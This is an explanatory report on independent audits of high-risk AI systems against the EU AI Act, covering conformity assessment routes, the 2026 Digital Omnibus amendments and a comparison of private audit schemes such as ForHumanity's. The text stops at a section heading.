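# Independent third-party audit of AI systems against the EU AI Act: how private audit criteria are built and tested

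## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems and who checks it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, requires disclosure in some other cases, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other systems alone. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a company must show that the system meets these requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the company does this check itself.

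An independent third-party audit is a check by someone who neither built the system nor has a stake in its sale. Such an audit is difficult to perform against the AI Act because the Act's language is broad. Training data must be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy must reach an "appropriate level", and two competent auditors could read either phrase differently. Private bodies, including the non-profit ForHumanity, several Fraunhofer research institutes in Germany and some testing companies, have therefore rewritten the legal duties as criteria, which are statements that an auditor can judge as met or not met based on evidence. The usefulness of these criteria depends on the law around them.

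Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. For example, a company that develops and sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

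Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The wording now in force is easiest to follow in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with additions and deletions marked.

### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system becomes high-risk either through the product it belongs to or through the use its provider intends for it.

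The product route covers AI systems that are safety components of products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or that are such products themselves. The product must also need a third-party assessment before sale. Section A of the annex now lists eleven laws, on toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to these products. Section B covers road and farm vehicles, marine equipment, railways and parts of aviation, where the requirements apply only once the sector's own rules incorporate them. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

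The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition would presumably exclude software that shortens waiting times for lifts but still include software that decides when the doors may close.

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) object to this whole approach, arguing that the Act borrows its risk classes from older product laws that were not written with the particular risks of AI in mind. They work at the German Accreditation Body but write in their own name, and they finished the article before the amendments. Their objection is fair, because a law that classifies pressure vessels by how dangerous a burst would be would not normally need to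 cover how unpredictably their software behaves.

The second route runs through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

1. biometrics: remote identification of people, sorting people by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition (but not a check that someone is who they claim to be);
2. safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity;
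3. education, including admissions, grading and the monitoring of exams;
4. employment, from targeted job advertisements to promotion and dismissal;
5. essential services: eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance, and the triage of emergency calls;
6. law enforcement;
7. migration, asylum and border control;
8. the administration of justice, and systems meant to influence elections.

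A provider can take a system off this list. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment that a person will make. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. The provider makes the initial judgement alone, although it has the most to gain from avoiding the strict rules. It writes down its reasoning, which national authorities may ask to see, and registers the system in an EU database.

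General-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots, fall under separate rules that involve no conformity assessment.

### What the provider must do

The requirements for the system itself are in Articles 8 to 15, which form Section 2 of the Act's third chapter. Article 17 adds a requirement for the provider's organisation. In outline, the provider must:

- **Article 9, risk management:** identify, estimate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over the system's whole life, and test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand;
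- **Article 10, data:** manage the training, validation and testing data, examine them for bias, and make them relevant, representative enough and as free of errors as possible;
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** write a file that demonstrates compliance, before sale, and keep it current;
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** build the system so that it logs events automatically;
- **Article 13, transparency:** give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks;
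- **Article 14, human oversight:** design the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it;
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** reach an appropriate level of each, hold it over time, and declare the accuracy figures in the instructions;
- **Article 17, quality management:** run a documented management system with thirteen elements, among them design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and a statement of who answers for what.

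Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the technical file. The provider must describe the system, its version and its intended purpose, and explain the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. It must also state where the data came from and how they were labelled and cleaned. The file must include the test procedures and metrics, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system, describe its risk management, and set out a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Small and mid-sized firms may use a simplified form. This annex is probably the most useful part of the Act for an outside auditor, because it lists the documents a provider should have.

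The AI Act does not specify what results a provider's documentation must show. Article 9 requires thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose" but gives no numbers. Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks whose development the Commission must "encourage". A provider of a credit-scoring system therefore picks its own accuracy metric and pass mark, and must defend both.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

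The Act addresses this vagueness through harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request to support a law. Once the Commission has cited a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity does not extend to other requirements, so the presumption from a standard on data quality would not cover human oversight.

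A provider need not use harmonised standards, but one that doesn't must itself show that its solution satisfies the Act. If the standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" with the same effect. Certificates from official EU cybersecurity schemes can also create a presumption of conformity, but only with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Private criteria have no such effect. The harmonised standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

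### Three routes through Article 43

Conformity assessment is the legal procedure for showing whether a high-risk AI system meets the requirements. The provider completes it before sale, signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2 to 8 | Internal control (Annex VI) | None | 2 December 2027 |
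| Annex III, area 1 (biometrics), harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | Internal control or notified body, as the provider chooses | Only if chosen | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, area 1, all other cases | Notified body (Annex VII) | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A products | Procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added | As the product law provides | 2 August 2028 |

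For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, with no outsider involved, under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation.

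Providers in the seven Annex III areas other than biometrics cannot choose assessment by a notified body under the Annex VII procedure. Under Article 43(2), they "shall follow" internal control, and biometric systems are the only Annex III systems on the list of codes that fixes what a notified body may assess. A company that sells hiring software therefore needs a private audit if it wants an independent opinion on its compliance. The Commission may extend the Annex VII procedure to the other seven areas by delegated act. In doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

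A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated and notified to the Commission. Under Annex VII, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then issues or refuses a certificate. Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that can go through this assessment. Their providers may choose internal control instead if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. They must use a notified body if they have applied only part of a standard, or if neither standards nor common specifications exist. Because the standards are unfinished, all of these providers must use a notified body for now. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

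A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and at most five for an Annex I system. A substantial modification that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment triggers a new assessment, whichever route applied.

For products under Section A of Annex I, the manufacturer follows the procedure already set by the product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. Jacobs and colleagues explain that most of these product laws draw on a common EU set of eight procedures, modules A to H, which differ in how much an outside body is involved. Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics have their own procedures.

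This route does not guarantee an outside assessor either, because some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it applies harmonised standards. The amended Article 43(3) keeps that option, provided the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of Section 2 of the AI Act. It seems odd that a system can be high-risk because its type of product requires third-party assessment, yet the product can reach the market without one. The justification in the amending regulation's recitals is that the third-party condition serves to classify the system and does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure.

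### What the 2026 amendments changed, and when the rules apply

Of Articles 28 to 43, which govern notified bodies, standards and conformity assessment, the Omnibus altered six:

- Articles 28 and 29 now provide for a single application when an assessor seeks designation under the AI Act and a product law together.
- Article 30 ties each designation to a list of codes for types of AI system.
- Article 40 obliges the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the product laws jointly.
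- Article 42 treats systems that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.
- Article 43(3), on regulated products, is largely new. It brings the provider's quality management system into the assessment. It also sends any system that falls under both Section A and Annex III to the procedure in the product law.

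Articles 31 to 39 and Article 41 kept their 2024 wording, as did the paragraphs of Article 43 on biometrics and internal control. None of the changes gives a private scheme legal standing.

The new Article 43(3) also lets notified bodies from the product sectors assess AI under their existing notification, if their independence and competence were already assessed on certain points during that notification. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, half a year before the requirements for the products they assess begin to apply.

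The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, now supervises many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When such a system needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment and must have a notified body carry it out.

The most visible change is the delay in when the requirements apply. The date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for Annex I systems moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The recitals cite late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. Parliament and Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The European Parliament's timeline lists 29 May as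 the adoption date, which must be wrong because Parliament adopted its position only on 16 June.

A provider that has sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. This grace period ends on 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. As of December 2026, no provider has had to complete a conformity assessment under the Act, so every audit against its high-risk requirements is still preparatory.

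### Audit, certification, conformity assessment and market surveillance

People use these four terms loosely, but the differences between them determine what effect a private auditor's finding can have. The company that sells software for ranking job applicants is again a useful example.

The law requires the company to assess the system's conformity itself, using the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The assessment ends in a declaration for which the company alone is responsible.

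The company may also hire an outside firm to audit the software, which means comparing the software and its records with a set of criteria. The firm gathers evidence and reports its findings. The Act does not define "audit". A company can commission one at any time and for any purpose, and may keep the report private.

A certification scheme is a set of criteria together with rules for auditing against them and issuing certificates. The certification body audits the software under those rules and formally attests that it met the criteria. Auditing and certification overlap with conformity assessment in one case, when a notified body examines a biometric system and issues a certificate as part of the legal procedure. A certificate from a private scheme is not part of that procedure, however strict the scheme is.

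Public authorities carry out market surveillance, mostly after a system is sold. They can require the company to demonstrate conformity, and they do not have to accept a private certificate as proof. The company must keep its documentation available to them for ten years. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and mid-sized firms. The AI Office may now also appoint independent external auditors to help it supervise the systems it is responsible for.

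### Where private criteria can be used

The Act leaves room for private criteria in four places, and in none of them do they carry legal weight of their own.

The most obvious use of private audit criteria is in preparing for internal control. Annex VI lists what the provider must verify but gives no method. Article 17(1)(e) requires the quality management system to name the technical specifications the provider will apply and, where harmonised standards leave gaps, the means it will use instead. Where no harmonised standards were applied, point 7 of Annex IV requires a description of the solutions adopted and a list of other standards and specifications. A provider can cite private criteria under both provisions. It then has a documented method to show an authority, but it must still persuade the authority that the method was adequate.

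The second use is voluntary certification. For hiring, credit or exam software, it is the closest a provider can get to an official third-party certificate, but buyers may mistake it for legal approval. The CE marking gives them a small clue, because an identification number follows the mark if a notified body was responsible for the assessment. Software that went through internal control carries the mark without a number.

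An employer or a public agency can also use a contract to get the outside check that the law does not impose, by making an audit against named criteria a condition of purchase. Further up the supply chain, Article 25(4) already obliges a provider and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The parties can attach criteria to that agreement so that the supplier knows what evidence to hand over.

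A notified body may use private criteria as an aid when it assesses a biometric system. The Act's requirements can be as open-ended as "appropriate" accuracy, and a well-made list of checks helps the body apply them consistently across clients. Its reasoned decision must still rest on the Act, so it could refuse a certificate to a system that meets every private criterion or grant one to a system that misses several.

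## Choosing a form for the criteria: the existing private schemes

Anyone who turns the AI Act's duties into audit criteria must first decide what form the criteria should take. Article 15, for example, requires a tool that ranks job applicants to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. An auditor could read the provider's file and answer yes or no to whether it names an accuracy metric and gives reasons for the choice. The auditor could also assess how much harm a wrong ranking would do and judge whether the provider's precautions match that risk. Or the auditor could run the tool on a fresh sample of applications and compare its accuracy with a minimum figure.

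The private schemes from ForHumanity, the Fraunhofer institutes IAIS and FOKUS, the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and the Swiss project CertAInty set out their criteria in different forms. The designers of each of these five schemes had to decide whether findings would be pass-or-fail or graded, and whether the evidence would concern a company's procedures or the system's measured behaviour. They also had to choose between one set of criteria for all systems and separate sets for particular uses, and decide how much of the criteria to publish.

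### How ForHumanity drafts its criteria

ForHumanity started work on the AI Act on 28 April 2021, one week after the Commission published its proposal, and analysed each later version of the text. Its *EU AI Act* page lists one scheme for providers and one for deployers. The division makes sense because an employer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants, for example, cannot produce records of the tool's training data, but does decide who supervises the tool and what happens to rejected applicants.

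Volunteers do much of the drafting, and anyone may join. Under the rules in ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, new members get access to the draft criteria and may comment on them word by word or propose new ones. ForHumanity considers the comments and revises the text until it declares the criteria "locked", so it keeps the final decision. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) reports more than 3,200 contributors to the organisation. ("AAA" is its abbreviation for AI, algorithmic and autonomous systems.) That figure covers all its projects, from children's privacy to cybersecurity, and does not show how many people worked on the AI Act criteria.

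The AI Act catalogue is not public. ForHumanity's page on the law contains no criteria, and no copy appears to be available elsewhere, so outsiders have to infer the form of the criteria from related documents. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023), apparently still the latest edition, contains the general rules. The procurement guidance, from July 2026, has criteria in the current format, but they are for organisations that buy AI systems, so an auditor would not use them to audit a provider.

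### What a ForHumanity criterion looks like

Each entry in the procurement guidance has an identifier, a category, the criterion and a method of evaluation. Many criteria begin with matters to consider and then name someone who "shall" do something. For example, when an organisation has identified a business problem and is considering an AI system as part of the solution, top management must appoint a team to justify the use of AI and design a solution that suits the organisation's needs. The evaluation method for this criterion is an internal log, register or database, where the auditor looks for a record that management did this.

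The auditor's finding is either compliant or not compliant. ForHumanity also rules out partial certification, so one failed criterion is enough to withhold the certificate. The verb in a criterion determines what counts as compliance, and the 2023 manual defines three such verbs.

| Verb | Meaning | What satisfies the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| SHALL | A requirement | Sufficient evidence that the organisation did what the criterion demands |
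| SHOULD | A recommendation | Evidence of compliance, or a documented decision to accept the risk of not complying, with reasons |
| MAY | A free choice | A record of the choice, with its pros and cons |

The 2026 guidance defines only SHALL and SHOULD, and leaves the auditor to evaluate a SHOULD "in context".

Systems that pass the same SHOULD criterion can differ greatly. For example, a criterion might recommend testing a ranking tool separately on applicants over 60. A provider that runs the test and fixes the problems it finds would pass, but so would one that skips the test and records why it considers the risk tolerable. A buyer needs the list of accepted risks as well as the certificate to tell the two apart.

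Failing a SHALL criterion does not always mean breaching the AI Act. ForHumanity uses "SHALL" for legal requirements and also for anything it considers feasible and essential to protecting people. For example, its schemes require an ethics committee and an algorithmic risk committee, neither of which the Act requires. A small company may give a committee's duties to a single senior officer, but the certification report should then record the arrangement as riskier and less mature. A provider preparing for internal control would want to know which failures concern the law and which concern only ForHumanity's own standards.

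Most of the evidence is documentary. The manual lists six evaluation methods: contracts, correspondence, internal logs or databases, internal procedure manuals, public disclosures and "physical testing". The 2026 guidance adds employee handbooks and diagrams. Only physical testing goes beyond documents, and it can mean an interview or technical tests with metrics and thresholds. The certification body may replace the listed method with another only if the change gives more assurance. ForHumanity does not accept a high-level policy alone as evidence that a procedure is in operation.

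### Lists of uses and companion certificates

ForHumanity adds criteria for particular uses in some fields. Its most developed list covers employment, area 4 of Annex III. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (draft, 20 January 2026) sorts tools into 14 categories, from job seeking to dismissal. *Projects*, its list of schemes, counts 62 use cases. These use cases include software that ranks résumés, video interviews that score candidates, and monitoring systems that can use chair sensors to time an employee's breaks.

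Each use case has its own criteria. An auditor applies only those for the target of evaluation, meaning the exact system, version, components and use that the audit covers. The January draft contains only the definitions, so the criteria for employment tools are also not public.

A detailed list of criteria can misstate the law. ForHumanity's draft covers systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, and one of its definitions prohibits this inference unless the purpose is safety, security or fraud prevention, or the worker strictly opts in. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, with exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. It makes no exception for fraud prevention or a worker's consent, so the draft appears to treat some banned systems as certifiable. ForHumanity could still correct this before it finalizes the text, but a company that relied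 on the draft would be taking a serious risk.

ForHumanity also expects companies to hold several certificates at once. Its 2023 manual requires a company certified under the AI Act scheme to obtain certification under ForHumanity's scheme for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, within the same 12 months. ForHumanity considers it "nonsensical" to check one law and not the other when a system uses personal data. The AI Act gives this view some support, because Annex V requires the EU declaration of conformity for such a system to state that the system complies with the GDPR. A provider that signs this statement should have some basis for it.

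The 2026 employment draft is less strict. It requires either the AI Act scheme or CORE, ForHumanity's general governance scheme, as a companion, and only suggests the GDPR, accessibility and cybersecurity schemes. ForHumanity may have relaxed its rule, or it may be relying on the AI Act scheme to impose the GDPR requirement. The documents are also not quite consistent about CORE, since *CORE AAA System Governance* calls it a prerequisite for all the other schemes.

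The argument for companion certificates is that applicants suffer the same harm whichever law a hiring tool breaks, but the certificates add costs that are hardest on small providers. Getting a scheme approved is also a practical obstacle. In Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, an undated interview, ForHumanity's executive director said that the organisation had submitted its GDPR scheme to the European authorities and was still waiting for approval.

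### Schemes built on risk and measurement

Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute near Bonn, published its AI Assessment Catalogue in German in 2021 and in English in 2023. The catalogue is essentially a structured set of questions that starts from risk. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues list its six dimensions as fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. They note that it combines process measures with technical methods.

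The developer first writes a profile of the system and its use. For each dimension, it then rates the affected people's need for protection as low, medium or high. If it justifies a low rating, it has little more to do on that dimension. For a higher rating, the developer analyses the specific risks, sets its own targets, and documents the measures it has taken in the data, the model, the surrounding software and daily operation. The assessor judges whether these measures are enough, then weighs the dimensions against each other, because improving one can weaken another.

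A ranking tool would probably get a high risk rating for fairness, while a system that spots faulty screws might get a low one. The catalogue can therefore adapt to the risk of each case better than a fixed list of yes-or-no criteria can. However, it requires a long written argument that somebody has to assess. This takes time, as Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald report in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (2025) after trying to certify a publicly available AI system.

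TÜV AUSTRIA developed its Trusted AI catalogue with machine-learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. The catalogue covers secure software development, data protection and ethics, but its most distinctive part is a performance test. The provider must state a minimum performance and define the cases the system is meant for precisely enough to draw a random sample of them. The system passes if it reaches that minimum on a random sample not used in its training. For a tool that ranks job applications, the defined cases might be German-language applications for office jobs in Austria. A good result would then not show a buyer how well the tool handles applications for warehouse jobs.

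The CertAInty scheme comes from Swiss researchers working with CertX, a certification company. They derived a set of objectives from 38 standards, guidelines and legal texts. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which are what an applicant must do to reach it. These can be processes, documents or technical methods. The laws and standards do not specify which technical methods to use, so the researchers selected 95 for examining a model's transparency, explainability, reliability, robustness, safety and security.

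One objective, for instance, is that the applicant should define metrics for the system's performance and reliability. It has three means of compliance:

- define suitable metrics for each high-level task;
- define the performance expected on the training, validation and test data;
- give a comprehensive justification for the choice of metrics.

Under this arrangement, an applicant can see what to do and an auditor can record exactly which part is missing. It does not set a required level of performance, and the auditor still has to decide whether the metrics are "suitable".

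The version of the scheme that Forster and colleagues describe has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance, distributed unevenly. Reliability has 36 objectives with 105 means, about three each, while human oversight has 62 objectives with 65 means, about one each. Safety has only two objectives. This version did not yet cover data governance, fairness or privacy, so it could not support an audit against Article 10, the Act's article on data. The researchers had cut the means for transparency from 100 to 53 and those for reliability from 156 to 105, which suggests that their first attempt was too fine-grained.

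Fraunhofer FOKUS, an institute in Berlin, takes measurement furthest with CABCA, a method for continuous and partly automated assessment. People translate a requirement into metrics and choose the acceptable values. Software then collects measurements from the system and its development tools at set intervals and compares them with those values. A conventional certificate describes a system on the day of the audit, whereas this method can detect a decline a few weeks later. This suits the Article 15 duty to maintain accuracy over time. But software can monitor only measurable requirements, and it is hard to see how a program could judge whether a provider's instructions are clear or its risk assessment is honest.

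### The choices compared

| Scheme | Finding | Evidence | Scope | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForHumanity | Binary | Mostly records, with some tests | General schemes plus lists of uses | AI Act catalogue not public |
| Fraunhofer IAIS | Reasoned judgement, after rating risk low, medium or high | Records and tests | General, adapted to each system's profile | Free to download |
| TÜV AUSTRIA | Pass or fail against stated minimums | Records and tests, with weight on measured performance | General for machine learning, tested on a defined use | Method public |
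| CertAInty | Objectives met through listed means, with rigour set by risk | Processes, documents and technical methods | General | Method and sample objectives public |
| CABCA | Repeated comparison with set values | Mostly measurements | General, with metrics chosen for each system | Method public |

Auditors need both records and tests to assess compliance with the AI Act. They can examine the quality management system required by Article 17 only through records and interviews, and good records also give some assurance about future versions of the software. But a company can follow every procedure and still sell a tool that ranks women below equally qualified men, which only a test of the tool will reveal. Forster and colleagues point out, however, that researchers built most of the software for testing robustness or explainability with little connection to regulation, so it is unclear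 how well the results show compliance. A scheme that relies mainly on records should still at least require tests for Articles 10 and 15, because the legal duties there concern the properties of the data and the system themselves.

General criteria take less work to maintain and allow comparison across products. ForHumanity's criteria even refer to "Relevant Legal Frameworks" instead of naming laws, so they do not have to be revised whenever a law changes. But the company must then work out which laws apply, and the auditor must judge whether it found them all. Criteria for a specific use avoid that problem and can address risks that general criteria would miss, such as lower video interview scores for candidates with a speech impediment. However, they go out of date faster, and there are 62 sets to maintain. The best arrangement is probably a general core with additions for the highest-risk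 uses, which is roughly what ForHumanity has chosen.

Publishing the criteria helps nearly everyone affected by an audit. Providers can prepare, buyers can find out what a certificate covers, and critics can spot mistakes like the one about emotion inference. Publication matters even more when a provider has to defend the criteria to a market surveillance authority. A scheme owner has to pay for maintenance, but it can let everyone read its criteria and still license their commercial use. ForHumanity funds maintenance partly through such licences and already publishes its procurement criteria on those terms. There is good reason to keep the exact test cases secret, since a provider that knew them could tune its system to them, but this doesn't justify hiding the criteria.

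### How much discretion binary criteria remove

ForHumanity defends binary criteria by arguing that auditors, who are liable for their final reports, will protect themselves by presuming noncompliance when a criterion is ambiguous. A clear yes-or-no criterion avoids this. The argument is incomplete, because the audited company usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to resolve doubts in the company's favour. Clearer criteria would still reduce both biases, because both depend on ambiguity.

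Some auditors agree. BABL AI, a company that audits hiring software, describes its method in *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*. It says that fixed public criteria remove ambiguity from the results, and that they are cheaper and quicker than having auditors carry out the risk and bias assessments themselves. BABL AI's auditors hold ForHumanity certificates, so its support is not independent.

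The argument for grades is that compliance comes in degrees. Under a binary scheme, a provider that forgot to date one test report and a provider that never tested its system both fail, and a buyer who sees only the result cannot tell them apart. The AI Act's requirements are also worded in degrees. But a four-level scale gives auditors three boundaries to disagree about instead of one, although a mistake at any of them usually matters less. Grades also make it easier for a company to advertise a poor result as a certificate. A binary result seems right for deciding whether to certify.

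The binary form, however, limits only what an auditor can report, not how the auditor reaches the finding. Under the 2023 manual, a SHALL criterion requires "sufficient satisfaction", and the certification body determines compliance in its "sole discretion". A procedure manual, for example, must be detailed enough to show that it is current, complete and in operation. Two careful auditors could read the same 40-page procedure manual, disagree about whether it is detailed enough, and give opposite answers to the binary question.

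The procurement guidance contains a more extreme case. One criterion requires top management to implement 18 governance functions, including risk management, resources, stakeholders, human oversight and conflict resolution. The evaluation method for the whole list is correspondence, so an auditor must read letters and emails, decide whether management has done all 18 things adequately, and report one yes or no. This leaves more room for judgement than a graded questionnaire that took the items one at a time.

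ForHumanity is aware of the problem, and its manual refers auditors to a library of templates, examples and common mistakes meant to help them recognise sufficient evidence. But the library's public index, ForHumanity's *Body of Knowledge (BOK)*, lists 36 topics, of which volunteers had completed only one, the code of ethics. They had not started on 21 others, including validity tests, reviews of disparate impact (whether a system disadvantages a group) and the different forms of human oversight. The index is undated and may no longer be current. If it is accurate, auditors have the least help on some of the subjects where the AI Act is vaguest.

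Binary criteria can also shift discretion from the auditor to the company. In the interview, Carrier said that no law specifies how far a model's behaviour may drift from what the provider originally sold before the model has departed from its purpose. The organisation must set that limit itself, as an ethical choice. Similarly, for fairness, ForHumanity defines adverse impact as a selection rate below a threshold that the company's own ethics committee sets, and offers 70, 80 and 90 per cent as examples. If a tool selects women at 75 per cent of the rate for men, a company with an 80 per cent threshold would have to treat this as a warning, but one with a 70 per cent threshold would not. An auditor who checks only that a threshold exists and that the company applies it would pass both companies.

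ForHumanity uses a binary label, but if the contract provides for it, the certification report may also state whether compliance is merely "sufficient" or has reached a "mature" level. This is a sensible compromise, as long as nobody takes the binary label to mean that auditors no longer exercise judgement.

The claim that binary criteria leave less discretion therefore holds for narrow questions of fact. Two auditors should nearly always agree on whether a test report exists, is dated and identifies the version tested. The claim fails for criteria that contain words like "robust" or "appropriate", and for criteria that combine many duties. A scheme owner could fix much of this by borrowing from CertAInty and splitting each broad criterion into separate items, each with its own evidence and a yes or no from the auditor. The 18-part criterion would then produce 18 findings, and a company that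 failed would know which parts to work on.

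## Turning a legal duty into criteria that can be checked

Narrow audit criteria are hard to derive from the AI Act because legislators did not write it for auditors. In five paragraphs, Article 14, on human oversight, covers system design, what human supervisors must know, automation bias and a stop button. Its first paragraph requires high-risk systems to be "designed and developed" for effective oversight but does not specify who must do this.

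The Act prescribes no method for turning such a text into criteria. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. isolate each duty and find out who bears it;
2. split the duty into single claims;
3. fix the meaning of open terms such as "appropriate";
4. choose a control or a test for each claim;
5. name the evidence;
6. record the link back to the legal text.

### The drafting procedure

The EU AI Act often states a duty in one article and names who must fulfil it in another. Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for everything in Articles 8 to 15, including human oversight. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A criterion for providers can therefore cover whether their instructions and training material teach a deployer's staff what they need to know, but not whether those staff attended a course.

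Even official guidance can blur this distinction. In its non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), asks deployers to write eight documents on what the system must support, on subjects such as risk management, data and logging. This makes sense for a public agency that commissions a system, but an employer that buys finished software could hardly write these documents, and the Act does not require it to.

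Once it is clear who bears the duty, the drafter checks whether one part of it could be met while another is missed. Article 14(4)(a) requires that the people in charge of oversight understand the system's limits and be able to monitor its operation. Someone could do the first without the second, so these are two claims. Point (d) contains four: the person must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing.

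A legal duty can be split into too many claims. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), warns that too many requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they are abstract. It is sensible to stop splitting when two claims would rest on the same evidence and could not have different answers.

Open terms need the most thought. Some of them describe a level and others describe an effort, and the two call for different evidence.

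| Words in the Act | What a criterion can ask for |
|---|---|
| An "appropriate" level of accuracy (Article 15(1)) | A level fixed before testing, with reasons based on the intended purpose and the harm a mistake would do |
| Risks reduced "in as far as technically feasible" (Article 9(5)) | A list of the measures considered, with a technical reason for each one rejected |
| Data free of errors "to the best extent possible" (Article 10(3)) | A measured error rate in a random sample, and an account of why further cleaning was not possible |
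| Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" (Article 9(5)) | A dated decision by a named person, made before sale |
| Oversight "commensurate with the risks" (Article 14(3)) | A comparison of each oversight measure with the risk it addresses |

The Act usually specifies what something must be "appropriate" to, most often the system's intended purpose. "Technically feasible" concerns how hard the provider tried. As worded, the phrase does not cover cost, so a provider that rejected a safeguard as too expensive would need a better argument. The auditor can compare the provider's list with the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which Article 8 requires compliance to take into account, and ask why any well-known safeguard is missing.

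An audit scheme can rarely set numerical thresholds itself. The JRC doubts that even official standards can set accuracy thresholds for every system, and expects them to regulate how providers choose their own. Private criteria can do the same, but they should require providers to record their reasons in a dated document before testing, which makes it much harder to invent a justification afterwards. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a company could justify any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible one.

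The next choice is between a control and a test. A control is an organisational measure that an auditor checks through records, while a test measures how data, a model or a system behaves. The wording of the duty usually determines which to use. A control fits when the Act requires a provider to document, keep or report something, but the properties required by Articles 10 and 15 need tests. Article 14 mostly concerns what people can do with a system, so its tests need human participants.

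A criterion should describe the evidence specifically enough for an auditor to request it by name. "Test report" is too vague, and "the report on the version offered for sale, with the results for each participant" is better. The drafter can also check the choice of evidence by imagining a company that breaks the rule and asking what papers it could still produce. If those papers include the evidence named in the criterion, the drafter has named the wrong evidence.

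Finally, the drafter records which words of the Act each criterion comes from. These records keep a scheme usable when the law changes. In July 2026, for example, the Digital Omnibus replaced Article 10(5), on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, with a new Article 4a, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows. A scheme owner with good records could quickly find every affected criterion. The draft European standard has an annex that serves the same purpose by matching the standard to the Act's requirements.

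### The LIST and RISE mapping

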